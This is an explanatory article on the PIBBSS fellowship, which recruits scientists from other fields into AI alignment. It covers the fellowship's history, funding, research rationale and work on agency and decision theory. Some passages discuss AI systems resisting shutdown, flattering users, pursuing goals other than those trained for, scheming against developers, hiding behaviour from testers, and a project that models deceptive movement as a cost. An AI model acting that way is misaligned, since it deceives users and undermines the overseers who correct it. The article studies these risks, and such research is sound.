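# The PIBBSS fellowship: recruiting scientists from other fields into AI alignment and the study of agency

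## What is the PIBBSS fellowship and how does it work?

The PIBBSS fellowship is a research programme that pairs scientists and philosophers from outside artificial intelligence with mentors who work on making AI safe. A fellow spends about three months on a single project, normally full time, and receives a monthly stipend. Most fellows are finishing a PhD or already have one, in subjects such as neuroscience, evolutionary biology, physics, philosophy, economics and law. The name is short for Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems, and the programme is based on the premise that people who study intelligent behaviour in nature and society know things that would help with AI.

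The first fellows started in the summer of 2022, and a new cohort has followed every summer since. The non-profit that runs the fellowship was also called PIBBSS until about 2025. It is now called Principles of Intelligence, or PrincInt, but the fellowship has kept its name. By early 2026 PrincInt counted 73 alumni, some of whom now work at AI companies, universities and government bodies.

### The problems that fellows work on

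Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. In its notice for *The Alignment Project*, a £15 million research fund, the British government describes the goal as ensuring that powerful systems "reliably act as we intend them to", without unintended or harmful behaviour. Builders with good intentions can still fail at this, because training reinforces whatever scores well on some measure, and a system can score well in ways nobody wanted. For example, a program that learns to maximise clicks on news stories may end up promoting outrage.

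An agent is a system whose behaviour people can usefully describe as pursuing goals. A chess program is an easy case, because people can predict its next move better by asking which move would win than by following its code line by line. A bacterium swimming towards sugar, a company and an ant colony are less obvious cases. Much of the work by PIBBSS fellows concerns where this description holds and where it stops being useful.

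Agent foundations is the theory of what agents are and how they reason, decide and change themselves. It consists mostly of mathematics and philosophy, and its results are meant to hold for any agent, whatever it is made of. A typical question is whether an agent that could rewrite its own goals would choose to keep them. In a review of its first summer, PIBBSS said the practical purpose was to distinguish forms of agency to steer towards from forms to avoid. Corrigibility, a system's readiness to let people correct it or switch it off, is an example of a form to steer towards, and power seeking is an example of one to avoid.

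Researchers in prosaic alignment assume that advanced AI will resemble today's machine-learning systems, so they study large neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Much of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained neural network, is part of prosaic alignment. A network is a very long list of numbers adjusted during training. Engineers can read every number and still not know what computation the numbers carry out together, so interpretability researchers try to work that out.

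Of the 20 fellows in 2022, about five worked on agent foundations and about seven on prosaic alignment, including two with experimental or applied projects. The others studied complex adaptive systems, digital minds and the ethics of machine learning.

### How it began

Nora Ammann and a colleague known as TJ announced the fellowship in late 2021 and organised the first summer. *Announcing the PIBBSS Summer Research Fellowship* invited researchers from ten named fields, including ecology, linguistics, legal theory, statistical mechanics and media studies, and left the list open. The organisers later extended the deadline of 16 January 2022 by a week. They partnered with the Swiss and Stanford Existential Risk Initiatives, two student-facing groups concerned with catastrophic risk, and with the Center for Theoretical Study at Charles University in Prague. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes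 grants for work on risks to humanity's future, funded the fellowship.

The cohort leaned towards philosophy and the natural sciences. By PIBBSS's rough count it had five philosophers, four people from physics and complex systems, four from neuroscience and cognitive science, three biologists, two economists, a chemist and a computational social scientist. The organisers were pleased with how many good applicants they drew from philosophy, physics and the brain sciences. They thought they had done badly with legal and political theory and institutional economics, and called that a missed opportunity.

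By 2023 Dušan Nešić had joined Ammann, and the two ran the second summer fellowship together while TJ developed the reading groups. According to *Retrospective* (Nora Ammann and Dušan Nešić, 2024), the pair's work organising the fellowship amounted to about one and a half full-time jobs, and they had outside help with tasks such as judging applications.

### From application to symposium

PIBBSS (2026) asked applicants to its 2026–27 winter cohort for a CV, a personal statement of 600 to 800 words and, optionally, samples of earlier work. Applicants need a PhD or comparable research experience and may come from any country. They do not need a project when they apply. After the written stage, they work with the organisers over three interview stages to discuss research interests, draft a proposal and find a mentor for it. Applications closed on 20 July, and the organisers promised decisions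 by mid-September for a November start.

In the first summer, by contrast, mentors proposed the projects, each based on a parallel with a biological or social system that the mentor wanted explored, and Ammann and TJ looked for fellows with the right expertise. They reasoned that an established alignment researcher's willingness to spend a summer on an idea was the best available sign that the idea had value. The current process gives more weight to what the applicant brings, though a mentor still has to want the project.

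Many fellows arrive knowing little about AI risk, so preparation starts early. In 2022 the cohort met in a reading group for six weeks before the fellowship, then attended an opening retreat outside Oxford. The retreat combined introductory lectures on information theory and reinforcement learning (training a system by reward) with sessions on AI risk. Some sessions covered how to reason about machines that do not exist yet and how to notice where an analogy between a natural system and an artificial one fails.

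After that the fellow mostly does research. Mentoring varies a good deal. One mentor in 2023 told Ammann and Nešić that the fellow had sent pages of useful mathematics and philosophy every week with very little guidance. Another described meetings in which the fellow explained the week's findings and the mentor encouraged him and offered contacts. The organisers also provide a series of talks and feedback on drafts. Speakers have come from inside the field and from well outside it; Michael Levin, a biologist, talked about agency at several levels in living things.

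Since 2023 fellows have also had to write reports on their projects. That year each fellow wrote three, at the start, middle and end. Each report set out the research goal, the plan and the progress so far. It also had to include a theory of change, which is an account of how the result could reduce the risk from AI, and a pre-mortem, in which the writer imagines that the project has failed and asks why.

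The second retreat is held near the end of the fellowship. In 2022 it took place near Prague, a few weeks before the fellowship ended, alongside a summer school on AI alignment. Fellows presented interim results and practised a technique called double crux, in which two people who disagree look for a claim that both their opinions depend on. One disagreement they tried it on was whether representations play a different kind of role in human thought than in the behaviour of cells. The last event is the symposium, where fellows present their projects in public. The first symposium, in 2023, drew about 170 visitors, and recordings of the talks are available.

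### How the programme changed

The table puts together figures from the organisation's own calls and reviews. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Cohort | Fellows | Mentors | Place | Length | Stipend per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 20 | 14 | Anywhere, with optional office in Prague | 12 weeks | $3,000 |
| 2023 | 18 | 11 | Remote, then six weeks in Prague | 3 months | – |
| 2024 | 12 | at least 9 | London | 3 months | – |
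| 2025 | about 23 (estimate) | – | – | 3 months | – |
| Summer 2026 | about 20 (usual size) | – | London | 3 months | $4,000 plus housing support |
| Winter 2026–27 (planned) | about 20 | – | Cape Town | about 3 months | $3,000 plus accommodation |

The 2025 cohort had an estimated 23 fellows. PIBBSS had 73 alumni before the summer of 2026, and the first three cohorts account for 50 of them, which agrees with the "around 50 researchers" PIBBSS mentioned in its call for 2025. The estimate assumes that the alumni count includes only fellows.

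PIBBSS made its largest changes to the fellowship after the first summer, because it was disappointed that too little of the fellows' progress had turned into anything other people could read before the summer ended. It judged that 6 to 10 of the 20 fellows had made interesting progress. When a reader of the next year's call asked where to find the projects, PIBBSS answered that most fellows were still working towards publication and that it would not give details without their permission.

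Fellows had several reasons for not sharing their work publicly, and not all of them were bad. Some teams had submitted manuscripts to journals or wanted to develop their work further first. Some projects were mainly meant to inform the mentor's own thinking, and in a few cases people worried that publication might help someone do harm. The organisers also thought career incentives played a part. Papers help a young scientist's career far more than forum posts do, so fellows aimed for papers, which can seldom be finished in twelve weeks, and this delayed criticism of their ideas.

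To remedy this, fellows in 2023 had to submit project reports on three dates and present their work at a symposium. Ammann and Nešić thought this worked. They were considerably happier with the 2023 output, and they published a list of each fellow's projects, which the 2022 review had not included. It is impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from the reports, because other things changed that year. The average fellow had about three years' more research experience than in 2022, because the organisers had noticed that inexperienced fellows struggled and decided to take fewer of them. All fellows also spent the second half of the summer living and working in Prague, with office and housing paid for, whereas going to Prague had been optional in 2022.

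The other constraint was the supply of mentors. Few people have worked on alignment for long, and each can look after only one or two newcomers at a time. In 2023 there were 11 mentors for 18 fellows. Most mentors had one fellow, some had two, and a handful of fellows worked without a mentor. The organisers had suggested this arrangement a year earlier, with their own feedback, other fellows and junior AI researchers partly substituting for a mentor. They would use it only if they were excited about the proposed direction and had good evidence that the fellow could work alone. Ammann and Nešić report that it went well and recommend it as a partial solution to the mentor shortage. The organisers picked the people least likely to need help, so the result is encouraging for similar fellows but is weak evidence of how the others would have managed.

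Mentors seem willing to take part. Ten of the 14 mentors answered a survey after the first summer. Eight of them considered the fellowship at least as good a use of their time as the alternative, and six of those eight considered it better. After the third summer, PIBBSS found that eight of nine mentors thought it somewhat or pretty likely that they would want to mentor again, and that six of eight rated the outcome of their project at 7 out of 10 or higher. These results cover only people who had agreed to take part and then chose to answer. Still, the mentors say they gain a collaborator with knowledge they lack, which is a plausible reason for their positive answers. Mentors named in the calls for applications include several who are well known in the field, such as John Wentworth and Abram Demski, who work on agent foundations. PIBBSS wrote before the 2024 round that a handful of new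 mentors joined every year.

In 2024 the programme moved to London, into LISA, a shared office for people and groups working on AI safety, and fellows spent the full three months together instead of six weeks. The organisers wanted fellows to meet people in the field beyond their own cohort. Fellows liked the office and apparently liked the free meals too. PIBBSS also hired a dedicated programme director, Clem von Stengel, who arranged extra sessions with nearby researchers.

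The organisers cut that year's closing retreat for budget reasons. They later regretted this and wrote that they had underestimated the value of a clean ending. Fellows and mentors had asked for a more cohesive cohort, among other things, which is a little surprising from a group that had just spent three months in one building. Perhaps a few days away together do more for a cohort than an office shared with many other people. The plan for the winter of 2026–27 includes retreats at the start and end.

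The 2025 round added a track on cooperative AI, the study of how AI systems cooperate with one another and with people. After the 2024 summer, PIBBSS had written that it wanted to try funding tied to particular research directions. The track looks like an example, since the Cooperative AI Foundation is one of PIBBSS's funders. For the summer of 2026, again in London, PrincInt offered $4,000 a month and help with housing. The Cape Town cohort, from November 2026 to February 2027, is the first in the northern winter and the first in the Southern Hemisphere. Its stipend returns to $3,000 a month, but the fellowship also covers accommodation, a return flight and office meals on working days, so fellows there may well be no worse off.

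### Who paid for it

After the Long-Term Future Fund's grant for the first summer, the next large grant came from Open Philanthropy, long one of the main funders of AI safety research. In March 2023, it recommended $239,000 for a summer research fellowship for academics. Eighteen stipends at the 2022 rate would have taken about $162,000 of that, leaving about $77,000 for two retreats, six weeks of office space and housing in Prague, and the organisers' salaries. Other donors therefore probably contributed.

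The second round of support was about seven times as large. In *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)* (2025), Good Ventures, the foundation that funds many of Open Philanthropy's recommendations, records three grants that Open Philanthropy recommended, awarded in April 2025 and totaling $1,686,290. It gives the same purpose for all three, again a summer research fellowship for academics, and no breakdown. Stipends for one summer cannot account for the total, because even at $4,000 a month, 23 fellows would receive $276,000 over three months. Either the grants cover more than one summer or most of the money goes to housing, offices, events and staff, or possibly both.

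The 2024 summer fell between these two rounds. The organisers cut the closing retreat, and the cohort of 12 was the smallest the fellowship has had. PIBBSS thanked the Long-Term Future Fund, the Cooperative AI Fund, the Foresight Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund for funding that year, but not Open Philanthropy. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money mainly from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, was also among the current backers listed on PrincInt's website in early 2026, though without an amount. PIBBSS told people interested in the 2025 fellowship that it would officially open applications once it had confirmed the money. The fellowship needs to recruit in January for a June start and depends on a few donors who decide on their own schedules, so it has trouble promising places much further ahead.

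## Why expect the study of natural systems to help with AI alignment?

In its call for the 2024 fellowship, PIBBSS described its approach as "a specific epistemic bet" that parallels between intelligent behaviour in nature and in machines can help people understand key parts of the alignment problem. Nora Ammann, who set out the reasoning at length in 2022, liked the word "bet" because nobody can be sure that a line of research will produce useful results before trying it, and because a field does well to make several bets at once.

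The argument goes roughly like this:

1. The AI systems that worry alignment researchers most are more capable than any that exist, so nobody can observe them or experiment on them.
2. Brains, evolving populations, ant colonies, markets and legal systems do exist. They learn, adapt and reach goals, or something like goals, when circumstances change.
3. Some of what holds of these systems follows from what intelligent behaviour requires, whatever the system is made of. It would therefore hold of an advanced AI too.
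4. Biologists, neuroscientists, economists and legal scholars have studied these systems for a long time, and they have results and methods that alignment researchers lack.

Ammann compared studying natural systems with two other ways of learning about systems that nobody has built. Most AI safety researchers experiment on current machine-learning systems and hope that the lessons carry over. Others, especially in agent foundations, start from an idealised reasoner and work out how it would behave, but they have trouble finding evidence relevant to their theories. Natural systems provide plenty of evidence about real things with limited time and energy, but those things are not AI. In 2022 Ammann thought this approach was rarer in alignment than the other two.

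The argument depends mostly on the claim that intelligent systems share principles. Many scientists outside alignment find this plausible enough to work on. IPAM (2025), a mathematics institute in Los Angeles, groups bees, bonobos, organisations and language models together as "intelligent systems" in a white paper, and tries to avoid treating humans as the standard case. Science of Intelligence, a Berlin research cluster, asks in its *Research Program* which principles give rise to all forms of intelligence, natural or artificial. Other researchers reject the claim because they regard intelligence as a collection of capacities with no common measure, and think comparing an octopus to a chatbot is a category error.

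Ammann's own, fairly modest claim was that principles which mostly hold across systems would be enough, and that the places where they fail would also be informative.

### Function and form

Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher who helped the organisers explain the fellowship in its first year, compared alignment research to predicting what aliens are like. The zoologist Arik Kershenbaum has written a book about what life on other planets might be like, without any known examples to study. He reasons from natural selection, which he expects to shape life anywhere, and concludes that evolution constrains function far more than form, because function depends less on the details of the environment. The wings of insects, birds and bats are built from quite different parts, but they all have to produce lift. It should therefore be easier to predict how aliens would behave than what they would look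 like. Shimi thought alignment researchers were in a similar position, since they do not know how advanced AI will be built but might still work out some of what it will do.

Self-preservation is a good test of how far this reasoning goes. Nearly all kinds of animals have some defence against being eaten, such as armour, speed or poison, because lineages whose members died before reproducing are gone. This doesn't imply that an advanced AI would resist being switched off, because a neural network doesn't have to survive to be selected. Training adjusts the network's parameters to raise a score, and switching it off overnight doesn't change that score.

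If an agent trains on long tasks, earns no reward when someone stops it halfway, and can influence whether anyone stops it, training will tend to reinforce behaviour that keeps it running, whatever its architecture. Selection also operates between models. Companies keep and develop the ones that customers like, so later models will probably be good at being liked, perhaps partly through flattery. But researchers would have to examine a network to find out how it represents being switched off, whether it feels anything about it, and how strong the tendency to stay running is compared with everything else it has learned.

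The example depends on a property that the animal's situation shares with the AI's, which is that staying in operation is advantageous. Science of Intelligence, the Berlin cluster, similarly holds that principles of intelligence, unlike those of physics, are valid only in ecological niches that share certain properties. Its researchers propose a principle, express it as a mechanism, and count it as supported if it predicts behaviour that nobody had yet observed. If they are right about niches, a biologist who wants to say something about AI has to know a good deal about how people train and use it, as well as about animals.

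### When a parallel is good enough to use

Ammann drew on Herbert Simon, an economist and early AI researcher, to judge when we can learn about one system by studying another. Simon pointed out that electricity obeys the same equations whether it comes from a nuclear plant, a coal plant or a windmill, so a person can reason about the current without knowing its source. Ammann took two conditions from Simon's discussion. The two systems must do the same job in relation to their surroundings, and the behaviour of interest must come from how the parts are organised and depend on few details of the parts themselves.

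She thinks intelligent behaviour is like electricity in this respect. This is the most optimistic step in her argument, because physicists have Maxwell's equations for electricity but nobody has anything comparable for intelligence. Until someone does, researchers have to check the two conditions separately for every parallel.

A parallel can suggest useful questions even before anyone has fully checked it. One of Ammann's examples concerns Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people aim at it. Firms aim at profit, which is only a rough measure of how much good they do for people, yet markets do supply things people want. One can imagine a market that supplies nothing of use to any human. One automated firm makes mining machines out of iron, another uses the machines to mine iron, and they trade at ever larger profits. Ammann asked what stops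 real markets from reaching this point, and whether economic policies against monopoly and similar failures could suggest ways of making machine-learning systems more robust. An economist might well answer that it is mainly the human customers at the end of the supply chain who stop this, which raises the question of what plays that role when one AI system grades another.

Pursuing such a question requires detailed knowledge of both fields, which Shimi argued was why good parallels went unexplored. Alignment researchers seldom have time to learn a second science, and he could name only one, Steve Byrnes, who had basically taught himself neuroscience for the purpose. Neuroscientists mostly had not heard of alignment and had no professional reason to work on it. The fellowship was meant to solve this by pairing an expert with an alignment mentor.

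Some of the work PIBBSS supports does not depend on a parallel between natural systems and AI. When PIBBSS advertised longer posts in 2023, its examples of past projects included using the collective behaviour of army ants to understand groups of AI systems, and assessing how far existing law could reduce catastrophic risks from AI. The ant project makes sense only if ant colonies and groups of AI systems have something important in common, but the legal project needs no such likeness, because courts can hold an AI company liable regardless of how its product works internally.

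Physics often contributes in this more direct way too. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, asks researchers to draw up a "phase diagram" of neural network training. Physicists use such diagrams to show the temperatures and pressures at which water is ice, liquid or steam. For a network, researchers would need to find a few large-scale quantities that distinguish one outcome of training from another, then learn which training conditions lead to each outcome. They can test this on networks they already have, so they will find out fairly soon if the idea is a bad one.

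In a later funding appeal, PIBBSS relied more on this broader case for outside expertise. It compared AI safety to the development of safe vaccines, which needed immunology, microbiology and epidemiology. The comparison fits legal scholars and economists well, because they study the society that AI acts on, much as immunologists study the system that a vaccine acts on. It fits an expert on ants less well, so the case for including one still depends on the argument about shared principles.

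### The 2022 research map

In 2022 Ammann and her co-founder TJ asked mentors which questions they most wanted help with from other fields, and sorted the answers into a map of six clusters. PIBBSS named the clusters. The question beside each one here comes from that year's project proposals, discussions and essays, and some questions could fit more than one cluster.

- Understanding and Interpreting Minds and Cognition: do people learn from praise and blame in the way that reinforcement learning describes, or does that theory leave something out?
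- Safe Interfaces to Human Preferences: what distinguishes an AI that assists a person from one that manipulates them?
- Processes of Knowledge Production and Reflection: is science as a whole a goal-directed process, and how could anyone tell?
- Social and Economic Coordination: when should we expect many specialised AI services, and when a few general agents?
- Evolutionary Selection for X: are living things robust to damage because selection favoured robustness, or because robust designs are so common that a random search tends to find them?
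- Information and Goals in Autonomous Behavior: in what sense do cells pursue a goal when they build a body of the right shape despite disturbances?

The alignment researcher Jan Kulveit suggested an ecology project to address the question about specialised services. Rainforests have a large flow of energy and very many species, many of which get their food in relatively simple ways. Where energy is scarce, there are fewer species, and some of them are more general in how they find food. The project would first have tested whether this pattern holds in other ecosystems, such as deserts and mountains, and then whether models of it reveal anything about how money and computing power affect the mix of AI systems.

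The idea is appealing, but it has an obvious weakness: a company can run a million copies of one general model and use them in every niche at once, while an animal can only be in one place. The ecological pattern might still hold, since running a large general model for a simple job wastes computing power, but ecology alone can't settle whether it does.

The question about robustness bears more directly on alignment. Ordinary training may find robust designs without much help if they are common, but developers will have to select for them deliberately if they are rare. The organisers hoped that the answer would also help with corrigibility, though a system that keeps working after damage is rather different from one that lets people correct it, and in some cases the two are opposites.

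### Present AI as a stand-in for later AI

The first step of the argument was easier to accept in 2022 than it is now. The first fellows finished their summer before ChatGPT came out, and researchers can now experiment on AI systems far more capable than any available then. If the aim is to understand advanced AI, it seems unreasonable to study ants instead of the most advanced AI that exists.

Lucas Teixeira, then PIBBSS's co-director for research, addressed this question in a reply to Ryan Kidd, a donor worried that PIBBSS was moving away from speculative research. Teixeira understood the founding idea to be that researchers can learn about future AI by studying existing physical systems as proxies for it. Deep-learning systems are also proxies in this sense. He called today's deep-learning systems impressive and arguably closer to the AI of most concern than any natural system is, but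 he warned that people make characteristic mistakes when they forget that they are proxies.

It is not hard to think of such mistakes. A safety method might work only because current models cannot yet tell when someone is testing them, or because they are bad at hiding what they are doing. Later developers may also use a different architecture or training method, in which case findings about the details of today's networks could lapse. What both kinds of proxy can offer is evidence for theories that would cover the later systems too. This is why PIBBSS, in the same funding appeal, wanted experiments on current models to lead to results that hold for any model. (Teixeira himself prefers research with quick experimental tests.)

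The argument applies to both brains and language models, but not with equal strength. A researcher can read every parameter of an open model, change one, and run the same experiment a thousand times, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. The systems people worry about are also likely to be developed directly from today's models. So when a question can be studied in a current model, starting there is usually better. Natural systems are more useful for questions on which AI offers few cases so far, such as how institutions behave over decades when their members want different things.

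### Evolution and gradient descent

The best-known biological analogy in alignment compares training to evolution. Evan Hubinger and four colleagues used it in 2019 to illustrate a possible failure. Evolution selected for genes that left more copies of themselves, but it produced humans, who make their own plans, pursue other goals, such as food, status and love, and use contraception. Similarly, training that selects a network for a high score might produce one that pursues something that was only correlated with a high score during training.

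Evolution and gradient descent work very differently, though. Gradient descent, the usual method of training a network, calculates how a small change to each parameter would affect the error, adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce it, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Evolution acts on a genome of about three billion letters, which is far too short to specify the brain's hundred trillion or so connections. The brain then learns from experience, without evolution correcting it along the way. When people used contraception, for example, evolution did not adjust their neurons to make them favour having more children, whereas a developer can penalise an unwanted behaviour in a model thousands of times in an afternoon.

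For this reason, some critics think training resembles what a person learns during their lifetime, and evolution is more like the engineers' choice of architecture and training method. If they are right, the gap between human desires and genetic fitness is weak evidence about how far a network's goals will depart from its training.

Defenders can answer that evolution and gradient descent both select by results, that different motives can produce the same results, and that the argument depends on nothing else. This seems right, and by Simon's conditions the parallel is good enough to show that selecting for one goal can produce an agent with another. But how often this will happen and how large the gap will be depend on details in which the two processes differ, so the parallel can't show either. People on both sides have tended to conclude more from the comparison than it supports.

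PIBBSS ran into the same difficulty with its first cohort. It concluded that insights from evolutionary theory would be hard to apply to deep learning until someone had worked out much more precisely which parts of one correspond to which parts of the other.

### How PIBBSS answers the objections

PIBBSS agrees that analogies can mislead. In its 2022 review, it asked researchers to watch for disanalogies between natural systems and possible AI designs, and described itself as sceptical of "interdisciplinary for the sake of it". A project should have a specific idea to test, or a specific reason to think that a field bears on alignment. By April 2024, PIBBSS was putting more of its resources into finding and developing bets of this kind.

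The organisation sees theory and the direct study of AI as compatible. Clem von Stengel, who ran the 2024 fellowship and posts as clem_acs, argued that fundamental work on agency and minds benefits greatly from close contact with experiments and is likely to inform practical safety work in the near future.

Studying AI systems directly also has pitfalls, and scientists from older fields may recognise them sooner. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a paper that compares research on "scheming", in which an AI secretly works against its developers, with attempts about fifty years ago to teach apes language. The ape researchers observed the animals directly and still read too much into what they saw, partly because they were a close-knit group who hoped for a certain result. The paper's authors take scheming seriously and want more careful evidence for it. A primatologist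 could help with that without believing that chimpanzees and language models work alike.

For projects that do rest on an analogy, the main safeguard in 2022 was the pairing of fellow and mentor. Shimi expected the fellow to know the natural system well enough to expose a shallow analogy, and the mentor to notice when it did not fit AI. This should catch factual errors, but it is less reliable against wishful thinking, because the mentor proposed the analogy and the fellow has spent a summer on it. Shimi also expected many projects to fail and thought a few successes would make up for them. That is a reasonable way to run cheap three-month projects, but it means that a single failed analogy is weak evidence against the approach, and only a long run of summers without a success would be strong evidence.

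## What did fellows contribute to the theory of agency and decision-making?

After its first summer, PIBBSS found that projects on agency made steadier progress than projects on prosaic alignment. Several of the agency projects started from expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice in economics and much of philosophy. In this theory, an agent has degrees of belief about what each option would lead to, and a utility function that gives each outcome a number according to how much the agent wants it. The agent chooses the option with the highest expected utility, the average utility of the possible outcomes weighted by how likely the agent thinks they are.

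John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the best-known reason to expect agents to behave like this. They showed that if an agent's preferences between gambles satisfy four axioms, the agent acts as if it were maximising the expectation of some utility function. Two of the axioms are that the agent can compare any two gambles and that its preferences never go round in a circle. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, presents this argument but notes the serious drawback that the agent would need unlimited computing power.

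### Goals as places where a system ends up

In 2022, Josiah Lopez-Wild and Daniel Herrmann, two PhD students in logic and the philosophy of science, worked with the alignment researchers Ramana Kumar and Abram Demski. They described five possible projects in *Formal Philosophy and Alignment Possible Projects*. One was to infer from an agent's behaviour which distinctions it draws between situations, which the standard theorems take as given. Another was to decide what an AI should learn from human preferences if they are so inconsistent and changeable that there is no right answer. The project they took up in their second post concerned how an agent can choose well, judged by its own beliefs and preferences, and still not succeed, as when a person with delusional beliefs maximises expected utility perfectly but fails at everything.

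The second post, *Bridging Expected Utility Maximization and Optimization*, begins with the example of a rock, which counts as a perfect utility maximiser if we say that it most prefers to sit still, or to roll when something bumps it. Any system can be described as a maximiser by assigning a utility of 1 to the exact history that took place and 0 to every other history, since whatever happened is then optimal. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) lists this problem among the difficulties of defining agency through expected utility.

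The theory does rule out some behavior when observers know of something the agent wants more of, such as money. If a man pays a dollar to exchange an apple for an orange and another dollar to exchange it back, he has the same fruit and two dollars less. He must be irrational, have no utility function over fruit, or not care about money. But with an unfamiliar system, observers may not know what it wants more of.

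The team therefore turned to a definition that does not mention utility, which Alex Flint had proposed in 2020 in *The ground of optimization*. An optimising system, in Flint's sense, tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, even when something disturbs it along the way. A ball in a valley qualifies, because it rolls to the bottom wherever it starts. Adding a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom makes the system more robust, because the robot can lift the ball over a barrier that would have stopped it. A rock on flat ground does not qualify, because it stays wherever somebody puts it and so has as many possible end points as starting points.

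This definition is broad enough to include a ball rolling downhill. *Defining optimization* raises the objection that people care about optimisation because it is unusual or impressive, and a rolling ball is neither. Flint accepts the ball as a weak case and treats optimisation as a matter of degree.

The 2022 team hoped to prove that agents who maximise expected utility form robust optimising systems. To do that they needed one mathematical structure that could hold both ideas:

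- The configuration space C contains every state that the agent and its surroundings could be in.
- A trajectory ω is a complete history of the system. It assigns a point ω(t) in C to each time t, and Ω is the set of all trajectories.
- An event is a set of trajectories. The simplest events contain every history in which the system is in some region B at time t, and the rest are combinations of these.
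- A probability measure P says how likely each event is.
- The target set is a region of C that represents the agent's goal.
- A utility function assigns a number to each trajectory, for example by adding up the utility of every state the system passes through.

They assigned probabilities to trajectories because the question "How likely is the ball to be here?" is incomplete without a time. Given a time, the answer is the total probability of all the trajectories that pass through that place then.

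The last ingredient came from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. He defined the desirability of a proposition p by splitting it into the different ways p₁, p₂, … in which it could come true:

Des(p) = Σ Des(pᵢ) · P(pᵢ | p)

Suppose p is "the parcel arrives today". A morning delivery has desirability 10 and an evening delivery has 6. If the parcel comes today, there is a 30% chance that it comes in the morning, so Des(p) is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 6 = 7.2. (The post gives the conditional probability as P(p | pᵢ) instead of P(pᵢ | p), which must be a slip, since p is certain once any of the pᵢ is true.) In the team's structure, p is a set of trajectories and the pᵢ are the smaller sets that make it up, so maximising expected utility means choosing the most desirable set of futures available.

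It is less clear what it means for an agent to choose, and the team considered three possibilities. The agent could select which of several sets of trajectories is realised at certain times. It could control the laws by which the system moves. Or it could be a physical part of the system, in which case assuming that it maximises utility limits the possible starting points. The team conjectured that the whole system becomes a more robust optimiser as the agent gains more choices or more control over the laws, or, if the agent is part of the system, as it more closely resembles an expected utility maximiser. They also wondered whether maximisers reach their targets by shorter paths, as a good robot hand solves a Rubik's cube in fewer turns.

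A proof of the conjecture would need an assumption that ties the agent's beliefs to the truth. Part of the conjecture looks easy, because an agent that gains an option can usually ignore it and so should do no worse by its own estimate. But that estimate may be wrong, and a deluded agent with more power might miss its target more reliably. In their first post, the team had discussed one suitable assumption, the grain of truth condition, which requires the agent to give some probability to the correct hypothesis. An agent could try to satisfy it by considering a huge class of hypotheses from the start or by adding new ones later.

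It is also unclear what makes a target "small". Distance doesn't work as a general measure of size, because some configuration spaces have no natural notion of distance. Probability seems better, since optimisers bring about things that would otherwise be unlikely, but by that measure a target stops being small once the observer knows the optimiser is there. If a room's thermostat is set to 20°C, a temperature within a tenth of a degree of 20 is improbable to somebody who doesn't know about the thermostat and almost certain to somebody who does.

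A reader suggested measuring how likely the target would be without the agent. The team agreed that this might work but thought it could be hard to define, in a principled way, what the world would be like without the agent. Another reader suggested using entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The team replied that for continuous systems, entropy depends on a choice of coordinates or a reference measure, so it has the same problem.

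Lopez-Wild and Herrmann were fairly comfortable with this, because they think probability and possibility are always relative to somebody's beliefs. On their view, the configuration space is a map an observer uses, and whether a system counts as optimising depends on the map. That position is coherent, but it makes the hoped-for theorem less useful for safety unless the map is a good one. The team stopped at definitions and a conjecture, and they don't appear to have published a proof since. The larger aim is also still open. *Math for AI safety* says the field would like to have a theory that could predict an AI's effective utility function from how developers trained it, and describes this as an important advance.

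In 2023 Tom Ringstrom studied a related problem, in which an observer sees a trajectory and has to infer the goal. He used linearly solvable Markov decision processes, a class of control problems with unusually simple mathematics, in which an observer can efficiently infer intentions from movements. An agent that knows how the observer reasons might take a longer route to mislead it, for example by walking towards the kitchen before turning to the safe. Ringstrom's project aimed to express this kind of deception as a cost function, and to identify what an agent must be able to represent in order to deceive.

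### Deciding as if before the facts were known

Martín Soto's project in 2023 concerned agents that can gain by ignoring what they have learned when they choose. The standard example is a game called counterfactual mugging:

1. A very reliable predictor tosses a fair coin.
2. If it lands tails, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid $100 had it landed heads.
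3. If it lands heads, the predictor asks you for $100.
4. The coin has landed heads, and you know it.

Paying now costs you $100 and gains you nothing. Before the toss, however, being the sort of person who pays was worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950 on average, while being the sort who refuses was worth nothing. Under the usual theories, you should refuse at step 4, even though you should have made a binding promise to pay before step 1.

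An agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, would pay. According to *Updateless Decision Theory*, the simplest version starts with a rule that picks the action that maximises expected utility given that action and the agent's observations, then removes the observations from the calculation. The agent still takes in new information, but it responds in the way its earlier self would have wanted, so it doesn't need binding promises.

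Now suppose the predictor uses a distant digit of pi instead of the coin, and an even digit counts as heads. An agent that hasn't calculated the digit gives even and odd a probability of one half each. With enough computing power, it could calculate the digit and refuse to pay if the digit is even. A logically updateless agent would pay anyway, because it decides as it would have before the calculation.

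This is much harder to formalise because, although the coin could have landed the other way, a different digit would be a contradiction. The agent also needs beliefs that leave the digit uncertain but are still good enough to plan with. *A failed attempt at Updatelessness using Universal Inductors* describes an attempt that used a reasoner favouring sequences with short descriptions. A short program can print all the digits of pi, so the reasoner in effect knows them already, and it gives hardly any weight to a sequence that follows pi for a long way and then departs from it. *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* covers an earlier attempt that set aside another obstacle, how to reason sanely about actions the agent doesn't take, to see whether logical updatelessness would then be achievable.

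Soto's CV lists the outcome of his summer as a technical report, *Logically Updateless Decision-Making*, written with Alex Appel and Demski, who mentored Soto. According to Ammann and Nešić, the work aimed to find an algorithm with certain loosely stated decision-theoretic properties, and to work out which of those properties are mathematically possible and which conflict. The researchers found an algorithm that had many of the properties but lacked some important ones.

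One property on the list was tiling, which an agent has if the agents it would build or turn into share its way of deciding. Soto explained the underlying idea as not needing commitments, meaning that the agent acts just as it would if it had been able to bind itself in advance.

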